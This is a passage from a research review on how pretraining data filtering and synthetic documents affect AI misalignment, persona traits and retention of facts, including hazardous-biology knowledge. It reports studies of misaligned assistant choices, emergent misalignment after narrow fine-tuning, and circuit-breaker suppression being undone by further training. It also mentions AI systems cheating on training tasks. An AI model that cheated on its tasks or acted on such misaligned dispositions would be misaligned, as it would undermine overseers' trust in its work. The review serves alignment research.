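The model that had misaligned documents throughout training ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered model, at 26.9% compared with 34.9%, while the one that had them in the continuation ended at 45.7%. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as some researchers have argued about toxic text. If so, the same kind of document can improve or damage the finished assistant depending on when the model trains on it.

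The team then trained the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and the assistants' misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. But after narrow fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four of the main models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the aligned documents did not meaningfully protect them.

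### Personality and general knowledge

Tice and colleagues also tested their models on TRAIT, which has about 8,000 multiple-choice personality questions. One question is about whether it would be all right to destroy someone's business in revenge, and two of its four answers count as psychopathic. The base model trained with aligned documents scored lower than the unfiltered model on psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The models hardly differed on the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and openness. The documents seem to have changed how the model predicts an AI will act in a crisis, but not much else about its character.

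Filtering had the opposite effect on the darker traits. The filtered base model scored higher on them than the unfiltered one, and the team thinks this is because it had a poor idea of how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random. This is a drawback of removing a whole subject. A model trained without any discussion of AI systems cheating on their training tasks may be less likely to think of cheating, but it may also fail to recognise cheating as wrong if it discovers how to do it. Post-training removed most of the personality differences between the models.

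The table compares the finished assistants on two tests of factual recall, MMLU and PopQA, and on the average of all seven benchmarks in the study.

| Finished assistant | MMLU | PopQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Filtered from the start | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
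| Aligned documents in continuation | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Misaligned documents in continuation | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Filtered from the start, aligned documents in continuation | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

One MMLU score fell from 0.53 to 0.47, losing about a fifth of its margin over guessing. That is a larger loss than Tice and colleagues suggest when they describe MMLU as largely consistent across models and report a drop of two to four points in the average. The continuation itself probably did not cause the loss, since the two other continuations in the table scored 0.52. With only one training run per model, the low score could be due to chance. PopQA scores barely moved, but the unfiltered model answered only 11% of the questions correctly, so the score had little room to fall.

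The continuation more than halved the assistant's misaligned choices and reduced its general knowledge modestly at most. This shows that a disposition can change with little collateral damage. It can't show that facts are hard to remove, because the aligned documents were never meant to remove the facts that MMLU and PopQA test. To test whether facts resist removal, the team would have had to measure what its models know about AI, the filtered subject, but the seven benchmarks cover general skills and subjects.

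### Is it the timing or the content of the documents?

Some alignment researchers think that early training forms tendencies that later training can only mask. Others suspect that documents this similar to the test questions would have the same effect at any point in training. The best test of these views would take a finished, unfiltered base model, train it on the same number and kind of documents that another model had from the start, and give both the same post-training. The continuation runs come close to this test, but with fewer documents. After post-training, their models did nearly as well as those trained on aligned documents throughout, which favours the second view.

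Tice and colleagues also tried two ways of teaching good behaviour through fiction during midtraining. They added 881 million tokens of public-domain novels, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and, separately, 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token. Both reduced misaligned choices much less than the scenario documents did. The team points out that most of the text in stories is plot and scenery, and accepts that the main reason for the difference may be that its scenario documents resemble its test questions.

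*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* provides the best evidence on the effect of timing. The researchers wrote a list of values, had a language model write short first-person comments on web documents based on those values, and inserted the comments into about a tenth of all documents. One model with 3 billion weights trained on the comments throughout its 500 billion training tokens, and another trained on the same comments only in midtraining. Both models then had the same post-training, on conversations written to match the style of the comments.

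On moral dilemmas that the comments had never targeted, the model with early comments chose the risky option 19 points less often than the model with late comments, which did no better than a model without any. In smaller models, trained on a fifth of the text, the early advantage was only about 4 points. Early comments also changed which values the model put first, from learning and creativity to truthfulness and justice. But late comments worked as well as early ones, or slightly better, at making the model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model).

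These results don't necessarily conflict. The aligned documents in the continuation described AI systems in nearly the same situations as the test questions, and late training may be enough to teach a model what to do in situations like those it has just read about. The moral dilemmas required the model to apply values to situations that its training documents had not described, which may take longer to learn. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in their documents, post-training and model size.

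On the moral dilemmas, the advantage of early comments appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the comments' style. Further training on chemistry teaching material weakened the values of every model, although those with early comments kept their lead. The chemistry training also raised the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored both the models' values and their resistance to harmful requests. Training on unrelated text can therefore weaken a tendency, although the multiple-choice and Python training in the other study did not.

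*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* includes a model trained without the harmful documents, which contained 5.5% of the tokens. This model still put learning and creativity first, as the unfiltered model did. The filter that removed text about AI changed how a model predicted an AI would act, but this broader filter removed crime, abuse and other harmful material, most of which presumably isn't about AI systems. A filter may change a persona only if it removes text about that persona.

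Introducing safety material earlier in pretraining does not always make a model safer. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* compares four models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. Three trained on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, then added examples of refusals and harmful documents rewritten with warnings. The fourth trained on safe text alone throughout. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started the added material at 20% or 60% gave the fewest harmful answers, and the model trained only on safe text gave the most. The study has no unfiltered model, so it shows that adding warnings and refusals works better than filtering alone, but not that filtering makes a model worse.

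*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. It finds that these directions form early in pretraining and that later training refines them without erasing them. The paper presents this as a reason to intervene early, but the finding is equally compatible with fast change at the end of training, if late text alters how strongly a model uses an existing direction. In that case, the old persona would remain available.

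### Traits that outlive the examples of them

Filtered continuation removes examples of a trait and relies on the trait fading. Two experiments with post-training data show that it may not. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the post-trained models often cite numbered articles from the list of values. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited it. The model with early comments still cited the missing article, on average at 21% of its usual rate, while a model trained without comments never did. The first model had therefore kept some of what it learned in pretraining, even though the later data no longer supported it.

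The other experiment used OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned its midtrained version on about 25,000 conversations and picked out habits that had become more common, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They then scored every conversation for how much it seemed to teach each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing the same number of conversations at random. Training on coding problems alone also brought out many of the habits. Even deleting all the bold type from the training data did not change the share of answers that used it.

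The best scoring method did work in a test where half of the data was risky financial advice that made the model broadly misaligned. It found 97% of the bad examples, and removing them cut misaligned answers from 19% to zero. The researchers' best guess is that the midtrained model already had an assistant persona with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations would bring it out. Midtraining had included a lot of text resembling such conversations. When they fine-tuned a checkpoint from before midtraining, the choice of conversations mattered more.

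Among the habits, only refusal decreased when the conversations that taught it were removed, and adding those conversations to the coding problems brought it back. These results come from fine-tuning, and continued pretraining on ordinary documents might have different effects. But they suggest that removing examples works best on traits the model has not already learned, and a checkpoint trained on the unfiltered corpus will have learned many of the traits that filtering is meant to remove.

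## What happens to facts and hazardous know-how that the new text leaves out?

A model seems to keep facts that its new training text leaves out, much as it can keep a habit after the examples of it are gone. The most useful experiment on this was designed to test whether a model that learned a fact in English can recall it in Persian. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) started with a small model trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code. They continued its pretraining on up to 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, from which they had removed chosen facts, and then tested recall in both languages. The English scores show how much the model kept of what it had already learned, while the Persian scores show what the filter stopped it from learning.

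### Five hundred facts removed from a Persian corpus

Each of the 500 facts links a subject to an answer, such as Albert Einstein to Princeton, where he died. Of these, 386 are about globally known subjects and 114 are about people, places and things from the Persian-speaking world. The mildest filter dropped every sentence that contained both a fact's subject and its answer, which removed 0.6% of the Persian tokens. A stricter filter dropped every sentence that named a subject, which removed 8.5%. As a control, the researchers dropped a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer.

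To test recall, they put the correct answer and four wrong ones into the same sentence and counted the most probable version as the model's choice, so random guessing would score 20%. They chose wrong answers close to the right one. For a capital city, these included the country's other large cities and the capitals of its neighbours.

| Training text | Recall in English | Recall in Persian |
|---|---|---|
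| English only | 55.2% | 26.0% |
| English, then the full Persian corpus | 52.6% | 46.6% |
| English, then Persian without sentences that pair subject and answer | 52.8% | 40.0% |
| English, then Persian without any sentence naming the subject | 51.6% | 32.4% |
| English, then Persian with random sentences removed | 54.2% | 47.2% |
| Persian only | 32.8% | 35.0% |

In Persian, training on the full corpus raised recall by about 21 points, while training on the strictly filtered corpus raised it by only 6. Random removal made no difference, so the smaller gain came from the missing facts, not the smaller corpus. The mild filter prevented much less of the gain. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model still learned the facts from documents that mention the subject in one sentence and the answer in another.

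The strict filter made almost no difference to recall in English. The model scored 51.6% after training on the strictly filtered corpus and 52.6% after training on the full one, a difference of five questions out of 500. It had scored 55.2% before any Persian training, but most of this small decline also occurred with the full corpus.

We can turn this into a rough share of the gap closed. No model in the study was filtered from the start in English, but the Persian-only model can stand in for one, since it had never read the facts in English:

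(52.6 − 51.6) ÷ (52.6 − 32.8) ≈ 0.05.

The true share could well be larger, because the Persian-only model was bad at English in general, so its score is probably too low for this purpose. It could also be zero, because a difference of five questions is within the noise.

This evidence that facts persist has a serious problem, because the model may have kept its English facts partly by continuing to read them. About 12% of the continuation was replay from the original English and code corpora, and the researchers filtered only the Persian text. Their general subjects appear a median of 196,000 times in the English corpus. If the replay was a random sample of the original text, it would have mentioned a typical subject more than 8,000 times. Unfiltered replay made sense for Oji and colleagues, who wanted the English knowledge to survive, but anyone using continuation to remove knowledge would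 have to filter the replay too.

The result also applies mainly to very well-known facts. The Persian-related subjects appear a median of only 284 times in the English corpus, and the strictly filtered model scored 21% on them in English, about what guessing would give. Since the model never learned these facts, its score on them is little evidence of whether learned facts persist. Specialised technical knowledge is probably closer in frequency to these facts than to well-known ones such as the capital of France.

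Testing a model in only one language can underestimate what it knows. Of the facts that the strictly filtered model got right in English, it got only 40% right in Persian. Someone who tested it only in Persian would have concluded that it lacked most of them.

### Facts that the model had not learned yet

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) removed facts from the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose checkpoints and training data are public. They worked with the versions that have 1 billion and 7 billion weights, very early in pretraining. They picked facts that the model had learned between two checkpoints, went back to the earlier checkpoint, and repeated that stretch of training with some of the documents replaced. As a control, they also repeated it with the original documents.

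The first test replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris", which made up between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents in that stretch. The model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that kind of question. The second test replaced every document that mentioned either term, and the model did not learn the facts at all. This removed between 17% and 44% of the documents, far more than any practical filter could remove. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either test.

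They also tried school science questions. No pair of names identifies the relevant text for these, so they used keyword search to find it. Replacing the best matches lowered the smaller model's accuracy on one set of questions from 90% to 48%, still above the roughly 25% that guessing would give.

These large effects show that filtering prevents learning. The model got these questions wrong at the starting checkpoint, so it had nothing to forget. In this respect, the experiment resembles filtering from the start of training. The difference between preventing learning and causing forgetting matters because models learn common facts early. Of the facts that the 1B model had learned by step 10,000, it already answered at least 80% correctly by step 4,000. Filtering the continued pretraining of a finished model begins long after that point.

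Another way to study forgetting is to teach a model new facts and measure how quickly it loses them. Nadkarni and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2024), who inserted synthetic text partway through pretraining to see how repetition and paraphrasing affect the learning and forgetting of facts. In such experiments, the researchers know exactly when the model last saw each fact. But the model has seen these facts only a few times, so the results probably overstate how quickly it would forget older facts that it has seen in thousands of different documents.

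### Text that contradicts a fact

Old facts can change quickly if the new text contradicts them. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on short texts about 52 well-established facts. Some texts gave the right answer, and others repeated one wrong answer for each fact. One false claim was that the rubber object hockey players hit is a ball instead of a puck. The false texts were written in the style of encyclopaedia entries, news reports, forum posts, social media captions and academic prose.

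When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. Churina and colleagues write in their abstract that more than 55% of answers flipped with anywhere from 50% to 100% false text, but their detailed results support that figure only at 90% and above. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly steady, so the models mostly switched directly from the right answer to the wrong one.

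The switch took little text. When the model trained on only false statements, its preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps, or roughly a million tokens at the paper's batch size (the paper gives 100,000). The whole run used about 12 million tokens. In the Persian experiment, the model read several thousand times as much text that omitted the facts, and its recall in English hardly changed. The two studies used different models, facts and tests, and the replay complicates the comparison, but the difference is so large that it is hard to explain without some effect from contradicting facts rather than omitting them.

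Churina and colleagues also found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones. The false answers partly carried over to questions in Russian, but there the models gave an unclear answer more often than the specific false one.

Churina and colleagues say that the models' overall performance did not degrade, but they also report a severe drop on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Continued training on true statements lowered that score only modestly. Late in training, when asked to justify a false answer, the models often produced repetitive loops or fragments. The training corpus contained only statements about the chosen facts, so these were far more concentrated than they would be in any ordinary corpus.

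O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar for hazardous biology, with much less success. They had a language model rewrite scientific papers to make their contents wrong, then mixed the results into the midtraining of a filtered model. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The team suspects that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that rewriting each paper separately failed to teach any coherent false belief. Thousands of papers with different errors give a model no particular alternative to prefer. The second explanation fits with the hockey example, where every text gave the same wrong answer.

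Filtering also gives the model no alternative to the fact. It removes the documents that state the fact and leaves documents about other things, so the continued pretraining rarely contradicts what the model already knows. Experiments on dispositions usually do train on text that goes against what the model has learned. Nadkarni and colleagues removed facts from the training text, but in the same study they reduced gender bias by swapping the pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions, so that the model read about female developers where it would have read about male ones. A difference between two such results could reflect the difference between omitting and contradicting information as much as the difference between facts and dispositions. The same problem arises when we compare the effect of synthetic documents about aligned AI systems with the effect of filtering out a fact.

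### Hazardous biology filtered from the start

Nearly all the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from models trained on filtered text from the beginning. Their results are the target for continued pretraining on filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues used questions from WMDP, a public benchmark that experts wrote to measure knowledge related to weapons but harmless in itself.

They tested the models in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt contains a question and four answers. In the completion format, it contains only the question, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives each answer separately, adjusted for length. Guessing scores 25% in both. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, with a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and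 nuclear weapons. That experiment used multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark.

The last column shows how much of the filtered model's margin over random guessing was lost. It is calculated from the published scores for the first three rows.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered from the start | Margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, all multiple-choice questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 46% |
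| O'Brien and colleagues, harder multiple-choice questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | all of it |
| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

Filtering from the start reduced the model's score on the completion test to chance, but the same model kept more than half of its margin above chance on the multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues' other filters, which left in more of the ordinary biology, gave similar results, with completion scores between 25% and 27%.

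Filtering cut Chen and colleagues' model's margin above chance on hazardous questions by a third, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code or ordinary prose. They also found it hard to tell in advance which classifier would work well. The classifier that did best on their synthetic test documents made the filter worse when they added it as a second step, and the filtered model then scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They think real web documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

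Rathi and Radford's token-level filtering also begins at the start of training. All three studies show that a model learns less about a subject when the text about it is missing, but none of them tests whether a model that already knows the subject would forget it.

The size of the gap affects what a continuation experiment could detect. Chen and colleagues' gap is 2.9 points, and each of their scores has a margin of error of 0.4. A continuation that closed a tenth of that gap would change the score by 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The completion test has a wider gap of 12 points. With 1,076 questions, its sampling error is a little over one point, so a continuation would have to close perhaps a quarter of the gap for the change to be clear.

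### What happened when training moved on to other text

One of O'Brien and colleagues' experiments comes close to measuring persistence. They trained their finished models further on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, to see whether ordinary use would undo the safeguards. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not rise. The comparison models had been trained on unfiltered text, and the team had then suppressed their biology knowledge with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Training on the unrelated articles quickly undid that suppression and brought the knowledge back.

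This is evidence against the idea that knowledge fades when the text about it stops. The circuit-broken models had lost much of their ability to answer the questions, and training on unrelated text restored it, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights. This evidence is indirect, though. A direct test would check whether the plain unfiltered model's score fell over the same run, but the team discusses only the filtered and circuit-broken models. WikiText is also a much smaller and narrower corpus than a serious attempt at continued pretraining on filtered text would use.

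A better test would follow unfiltered pretraining with filtered midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues left out this combination, though it matters most here. They compared five others: no filter at all, and each pairing of a strict or mild filter in pretraining with a strict or mild filter in midtraining. Everything needed to run the test is available. The team has released the checkpoint from just before midtraining, after 500 billion unfiltered tokens, and the fully unfiltered and fully filtered models could serve as endpoints for comparison. Midtraining takes 50 billion tokens, one eleventh of the full run, so the test would need about 1,400 chip-hours and cost about $2,500 at $1.75 an hour. The strict filter would remove about 9% of the documents.

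The experimenters would need to score the starting checkpoint as well as the finished models, because only a fall below the starting score would show that knowledge had been lost. Academic papers make up 23% of the midtraining text, so an unfiltered model presumably keeps learning biology at this stage. Suppose its completion score rises from 32% to 36% during ordinary midtraining but stays at 32% when the text is filtered (the 32% and the flat result are invented). The filtered run would then end four points below the unfiltered one and seem to have closed a third of the gap, although the model had lost no knowledge.

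The multiple-choice score would be harder to interpret. The midtraining mixture contains a good deal of text in the form of instructions and questions, which O'Brien and colleagues included to familiarize their models with such tasks. A model could therefore get better at answering multiple-choice questions during filtered midtraining while its knowledge of the subject stayed the same or shrank.

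### How much do multiple-choice questions measure knowledge?

A model can often pick the right answer without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the full set of hazardous biology questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing. When they showed three larger models the four answers without the question, all three picked the right one for 405 questions, almost a third of the set. The "harder" questions in the table above are the other 868.

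The easy questions also exaggerate the effect of filtering when it is measured in percentage points. On the 405 questions that the larger models could answer blind, the strict filter lowered the score by 24 points, from 73% to 49%, compared with about 8 points on the rest. So even the shortcuts seem to depend on some familiarity with the subject. A model that has read a lot of virology may recognise which of four statements sounds like virology without knowing the answer to the question.

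Oji and colleagues saw the same thing with ordinary facts. The strictly filtered model scored 32% in Persian and 52% in English when they chose the four wrong answers carefully, and 42% and 67% when they drew them at random from other questions. If a question asks for an Iranian poet's birthplace and only one option is in Iran, a model can guess the answer from the name alone.

The completion format removes some of these clues, because the model never sees the options together. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to draw out the filtered models' knowledge by adding an optimised disturbance to their internal activity. This raised the multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but did not work on the completion test. They speculate that the disturbance brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Completion is therefore the better test of whether a fact is gone, but it may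 miss some of what a model knows. Even the unfiltered model gave the right answer the highest probability on only 36% of these questions.

Using a single knowledge test would badly distort a comparison with dispositions. Filtering from the start removed all of the measured biology knowledge by the completion score, but less than half by the multiple-choice score. The same continued pretraining run could therefore look like a success on one format and a failure on the other.

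### Facts about a procedure and the ability to carry it out

Every question in these tests requires a single answer, even the WMDP questions about laboratory techniques, so any claim about procedural knowledge is an inference. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark measures factual knowledge related to biological risk, and that the capability itself may also require skills such as using tools and interpreting images.

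A test of single facts could understate or overstate how much filtering reduces a model's knowledge of procedures. A procedure depends on many details at once. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each of ten necessary details right, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. At 80% each, it does so about 11% of the time. A modest loss of facts could therefore make the model much less able to give a correct procedure, and a test of single facts would understate the filter's effect.

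Much of what makes someone good at practical work is general. A cook who has never made a soufflé can follow a recipe for one because she knows how to separate eggs and judge when something is done. A filter for dangerous subjects leaves most ordinary science in place, and a model may learn from that science how to plan an experiment or find a fault. If so, a few missing facts would matter less, because someone could supply them.

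O'Brien and colleagues have some evidence for this second possibility. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed much of what the models could recall about the subject, but they could still read a text about it and use what they found. However, this was a reading comprehension test with the answers in the abstracts, and a long procedure would demand much more.

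None of the continuation experiments tests procedural knowledge. The Persian study tested recall of names, places and occupations, and the study of false statements used questions such as the atomic number of gold. Researchers could fill this gap most safely by testing a harmless skill. For example, they could remove every document about bicycle repair from a continuation, then test whether the model still knows what rubber solution is for and, separately, whether it can put the steps of a repair in order and find the mistake in a bad set of instructions. For comparison, they would also need a model trained without those documents from the start, because a model might pass these tests using only general knowledge of tools and glue.

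## Why would style shift sooner than facts disappear?

None of the experiments so far measured changes in style and knowledge on the same scale. Zhang and Wu (2024) did so in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*. They continued training finished base models on abstracts of biomedical papers, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, and tracked topic, style and facts separately. They didn't filter the text, but their results suggest why a model's style might change long before its knowledge does.

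### Splitting a text's probability into three parts

A language model gives any text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zhang and Wu treat that number as a product of three factors:

p(text) = p(topic) × p(facts, given the topic) × p(style, given the topic).

The split is approximate, and it assumes that facts and style are independent once the topic is fixed. Nobody can read the factors off a model directly, but a ratio between two of them is easy to get. If two documents share a topic and facts and differ only in style, dividing one probability by the other cancels everything except style. Averaged over many such pairs, this gives

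log [p(style A) ÷ p(style B)] ≈ average log p(version in style A) − average log p(version in style B).

If the result goes up during training, the model has come to favour style A. The same subtraction works for topics and facts.

Zhang and Wu had ChatGPT write the pairs from 1,000 PubMed abstracts and 1,000 web documents from C4, a general corpus. One abstract described a Covid vaccine trial in 148 transplant patients. ChatGPT retold it casually and as a rap. To change the topic, it turned the patients into 148 painters experimenting with greyscale but kept the structure and percentages. To change the facts, it swapped the medical terms for random ones, so that the patients had received brain grafts and an HIV vaccine. Human checkers fully approved at least 93% of the rewrites they sampled from each set.

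The factual measure is the weakest of the three. A text about brain grafts is false, but it is also strange, and a model could assign a higher probability to the original because "kidney" and "transplant" often occur together. Before any further training, LLaMA 2 13B already had a perplexity of 9.3 on the scrambled abstracts, compared with 5.7 on the originals and 6.2 on the casual versions. Zhang and Wu checked the measure against medical questions from MMLU and found that scores on the measure and accuracy on the questions rose together, but accuracy rose only slightly. Averaged over six medical subjects, LLaMA 2 7B went from 47.1% to 48.7% after training on a million abstracts.

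### What changed quickly and what changed slowly

The team trained GPT-2 XL and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA 2 on up to a million abstracts, totaling less than a billion tokens. In every model, the biomedical topic and the academic style gained probability quickly, while the factual ratio changed more slowly. Rap, the style least like an abstract, lost more probability than casual prose. Most of the ratios changed roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts had about as much effect as going from 100,000 to a million.

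The shift in topic and style was strongest in the first ten tokens of a document, where 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts were enough to produce it. From about the hundredth token on, the shift was much weaker but kept growing with more data. Factual learning was spread fairly evenly across the text, since a fact can appear anywhere in an abstract.

Shifting a model's style and topic also required training very few numbers. Zhang and Wu compared full training with low-rank training, which restricts the changes in the weights to simple patterns described by a small set of numbers. At the lowest setting, they trained 0.04% as many numbers as the model has weights (one passage in the paper gives 0.02%), and topic and style still shifted about as far as with full training. Factual learning fell well behind full training once there were many abstracts to learn from.

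A higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, strengthened the shift in topic and style but did not speed up factual learning. Mixing in some Wikipedia text weakened the shift only a little. The same broad pattern appeared with court opinions and with reviews of car products, though the style shift was smaller for the reviews, which are already casual and varied.

### Most of the "forgetting" on web text was not about facts

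Models trained on a narrow corpus get worse at predicting general text, which researchers often call forgetting. Zhang and Wu changed one factor at a time in the C4 documents to find where the extra loss came from. Most of it came from the model's shift toward biomedical subjects and academic prose. The part due to facts grew steadily with more training but remained small.

This directly supports the earlier caution about perplexity. A model can become noticeably worse at predicting web pages mainly because it predicts openings like those of scientific papers.

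The results on general benchmarks are similar. At the learning rate the team chose for its main experiments, training on a million abstracts barely changed LLaMA 2 7B's five-shot MMLU score, which went from 46.6% to 46.5%. At a rate almost seven times higher, the score fell to 42.1%, a loss of about a fifth of its margin over guessing. The higher rate also strengthened the topic and style bias, so some of that loss may reflect a distorted way of answering rather than lost facts.

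### The gradient argument

If the model gave a token probability p, the correction that training makes to that token's score is proportional to

(1 if the token came next, otherwise 0) − p.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model sets the tone of each document with a single choice between a civil opening and a toxic one. The unfiltered corpus has 2 toxic documents in every 100, and the model has learned that rate. Each of the 98 civil documents then pushes the model towards civility by 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, for a total of 1.96. Each of the 2 toxic documents pushes it the other way by 0.98, also for a total of 1.96. The pushes cancel, so the rate stays at 2%.

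Once filtering removes the toxic documents, each civil document still pushes the model toward civility by 0.02 and nothing pushes the other way, so the toxic rate starts to fall. Every remaining document contributes because every document has an opening.

Filtering out a fact, by contrast, doesn't train the model to replace it. Suppose the filter removes every document that mentions where a certain chemist was born. Training no longer reinforces the right answer, but it doesn't correct the model toward another town either, because the remaining documents don't mention the chemist's birthplace. The answer can fade only through interference, meaning side effects of the corrections that training makes to other predictions.

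*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula by Ren and Sutherland for such side effects. For a small step of training on a text x, the log-probabilities of the possible answers to another prompt x′ change by approximately

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y).

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the error on the training text x, whose correct continuation is y. K measures how much the same weights affect the model's scores on both texts, and A converts the change in scores into a change in log-probabilities. If K is zero, training on x doesn't change the model's predictions on x′. In an example with images of handwritten digits, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that K stays fairly stable during training, while G changes.

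The direction of these effects matters as much as their size. Suppose 10,000 documents each move a score by 0.0001. If they all push in the same direction, as they roughly do on tone, the score moves by 1. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundred times less. Real effects are neither perfectly aligned nor perfectly random, so the gap will usually be smaller.

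By this argument, how readily a disposition or a fact changes depends on whether the relevant situation still comes up in the filtered text. A toxicity filter leaves many passages in which the model has to choose a tone. Tice and colleagues' blocklist leaves few passages in which an AI has to act, so a tendency to choose the misaligned action would persist much as an unmentioned fact does. Facts should change quickly if the question keeps coming up with a different answer, as Churina and colleagues found with their false statements.

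So the argument supports the claim for general tone, but gives much less support for dispositions specific to one subject if the filter removes that subject.

### Two per cent, twenty-five times

Scoring a model by the most toxic of 25 samples, as the toxicity experiments do, makes a small change in its tone look large. If each sample has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic is about 40%. Lowering the chance per sample to 0.4% reduces that to about 10%.

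The 2% could be the product of a 2.5% chance of starting an insult and an 80% chance of finishing it. If continued training lowers the chance of starting to 0.5% and changes nothing else, the product falls to 0.4% and the measured toxicity falls from 40% to 10%. The model is still as able to write an insult as before, and if someone types the first few words of one, it will finish it 80% of the time.

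The division is less neat in real models. Training on clean text made Gehman and colleagues' GPT-2 less toxic even with toxic prompts, so the training changed more than the start of the model's output. But the effect was larger without a prompt, as one would expect from Zhang and Wu's results on early and late tokens.

The example also predicts diminishing returns. Each clean document pushes by an amount equal to the remaining toxic rate p, so the push weakens as p falls. For small p, 1/p then grows in proportion to the number of documents. Cutting p from 2% to 0.4% raises 1/p by 200, while the next fivefold cut, to 0.08%, raises it by 1,000 and so requires five times as many documents. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with most of the drop in toxicity coming early in training.

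### How an unmentioned fact can still be lost

Interference can be severe under some conditions. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 models to answer short factual questions. In the main experiment, the model could already answer half of the training questions but not the other half. The researchers then tested it on facts that it had recalled reliably before training and that were not in the training set.

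Accuracy on those unseen facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the model was trained only on questions it could already answer, accuracy on the unseen facts held steady, ending at 96%. The drop therefore came from learning new facts, since further training alone caused no measurable loss.

It also depended on which new facts. The team invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. A million name-like places cost the model 39 points on real locations. A million codes cost it at most 4. With 10,000 places of four kinds, the losses followed how closely the model's internal representations of the new names resembled those of real cities:

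| Kind of new name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name built from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory in which each subject is a key that retrieves an answer. In that model, the chance of forgetting a fact rises as the following ratio falls:

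m ÷ (η × √(S ÷ d)).

The margin m is the right answer's lead over its closest rival, d is the number of dimensions in the representation, and S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. The typical disturbance grows only with the square root of the number of new facts, as in the random sum above. The team presents the formula as a guide to which facts are affected most, not to the exact size of the effect.

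A filtered web corpus contains many new facts about people and places with ordinary names, so training on it should erode some of the model's existing knowledge, starting with the facts it holds only weakly. Knowledge of hazardous biology might also erode more easily than the simple argument implies, because a precise filter leaves in the ordinary biology that most resembles it. This is a guess from the formula, though, and such similar text could equally help preserve the knowledge by keeping it in use.

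Measured recall can also collapse quickly while the facts remain stored. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 1B on documents about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. Recall of older, unrelated facts dropped when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. It recovered as the model learned them, even though the old facts never reappeared in training, and then declined slowly.

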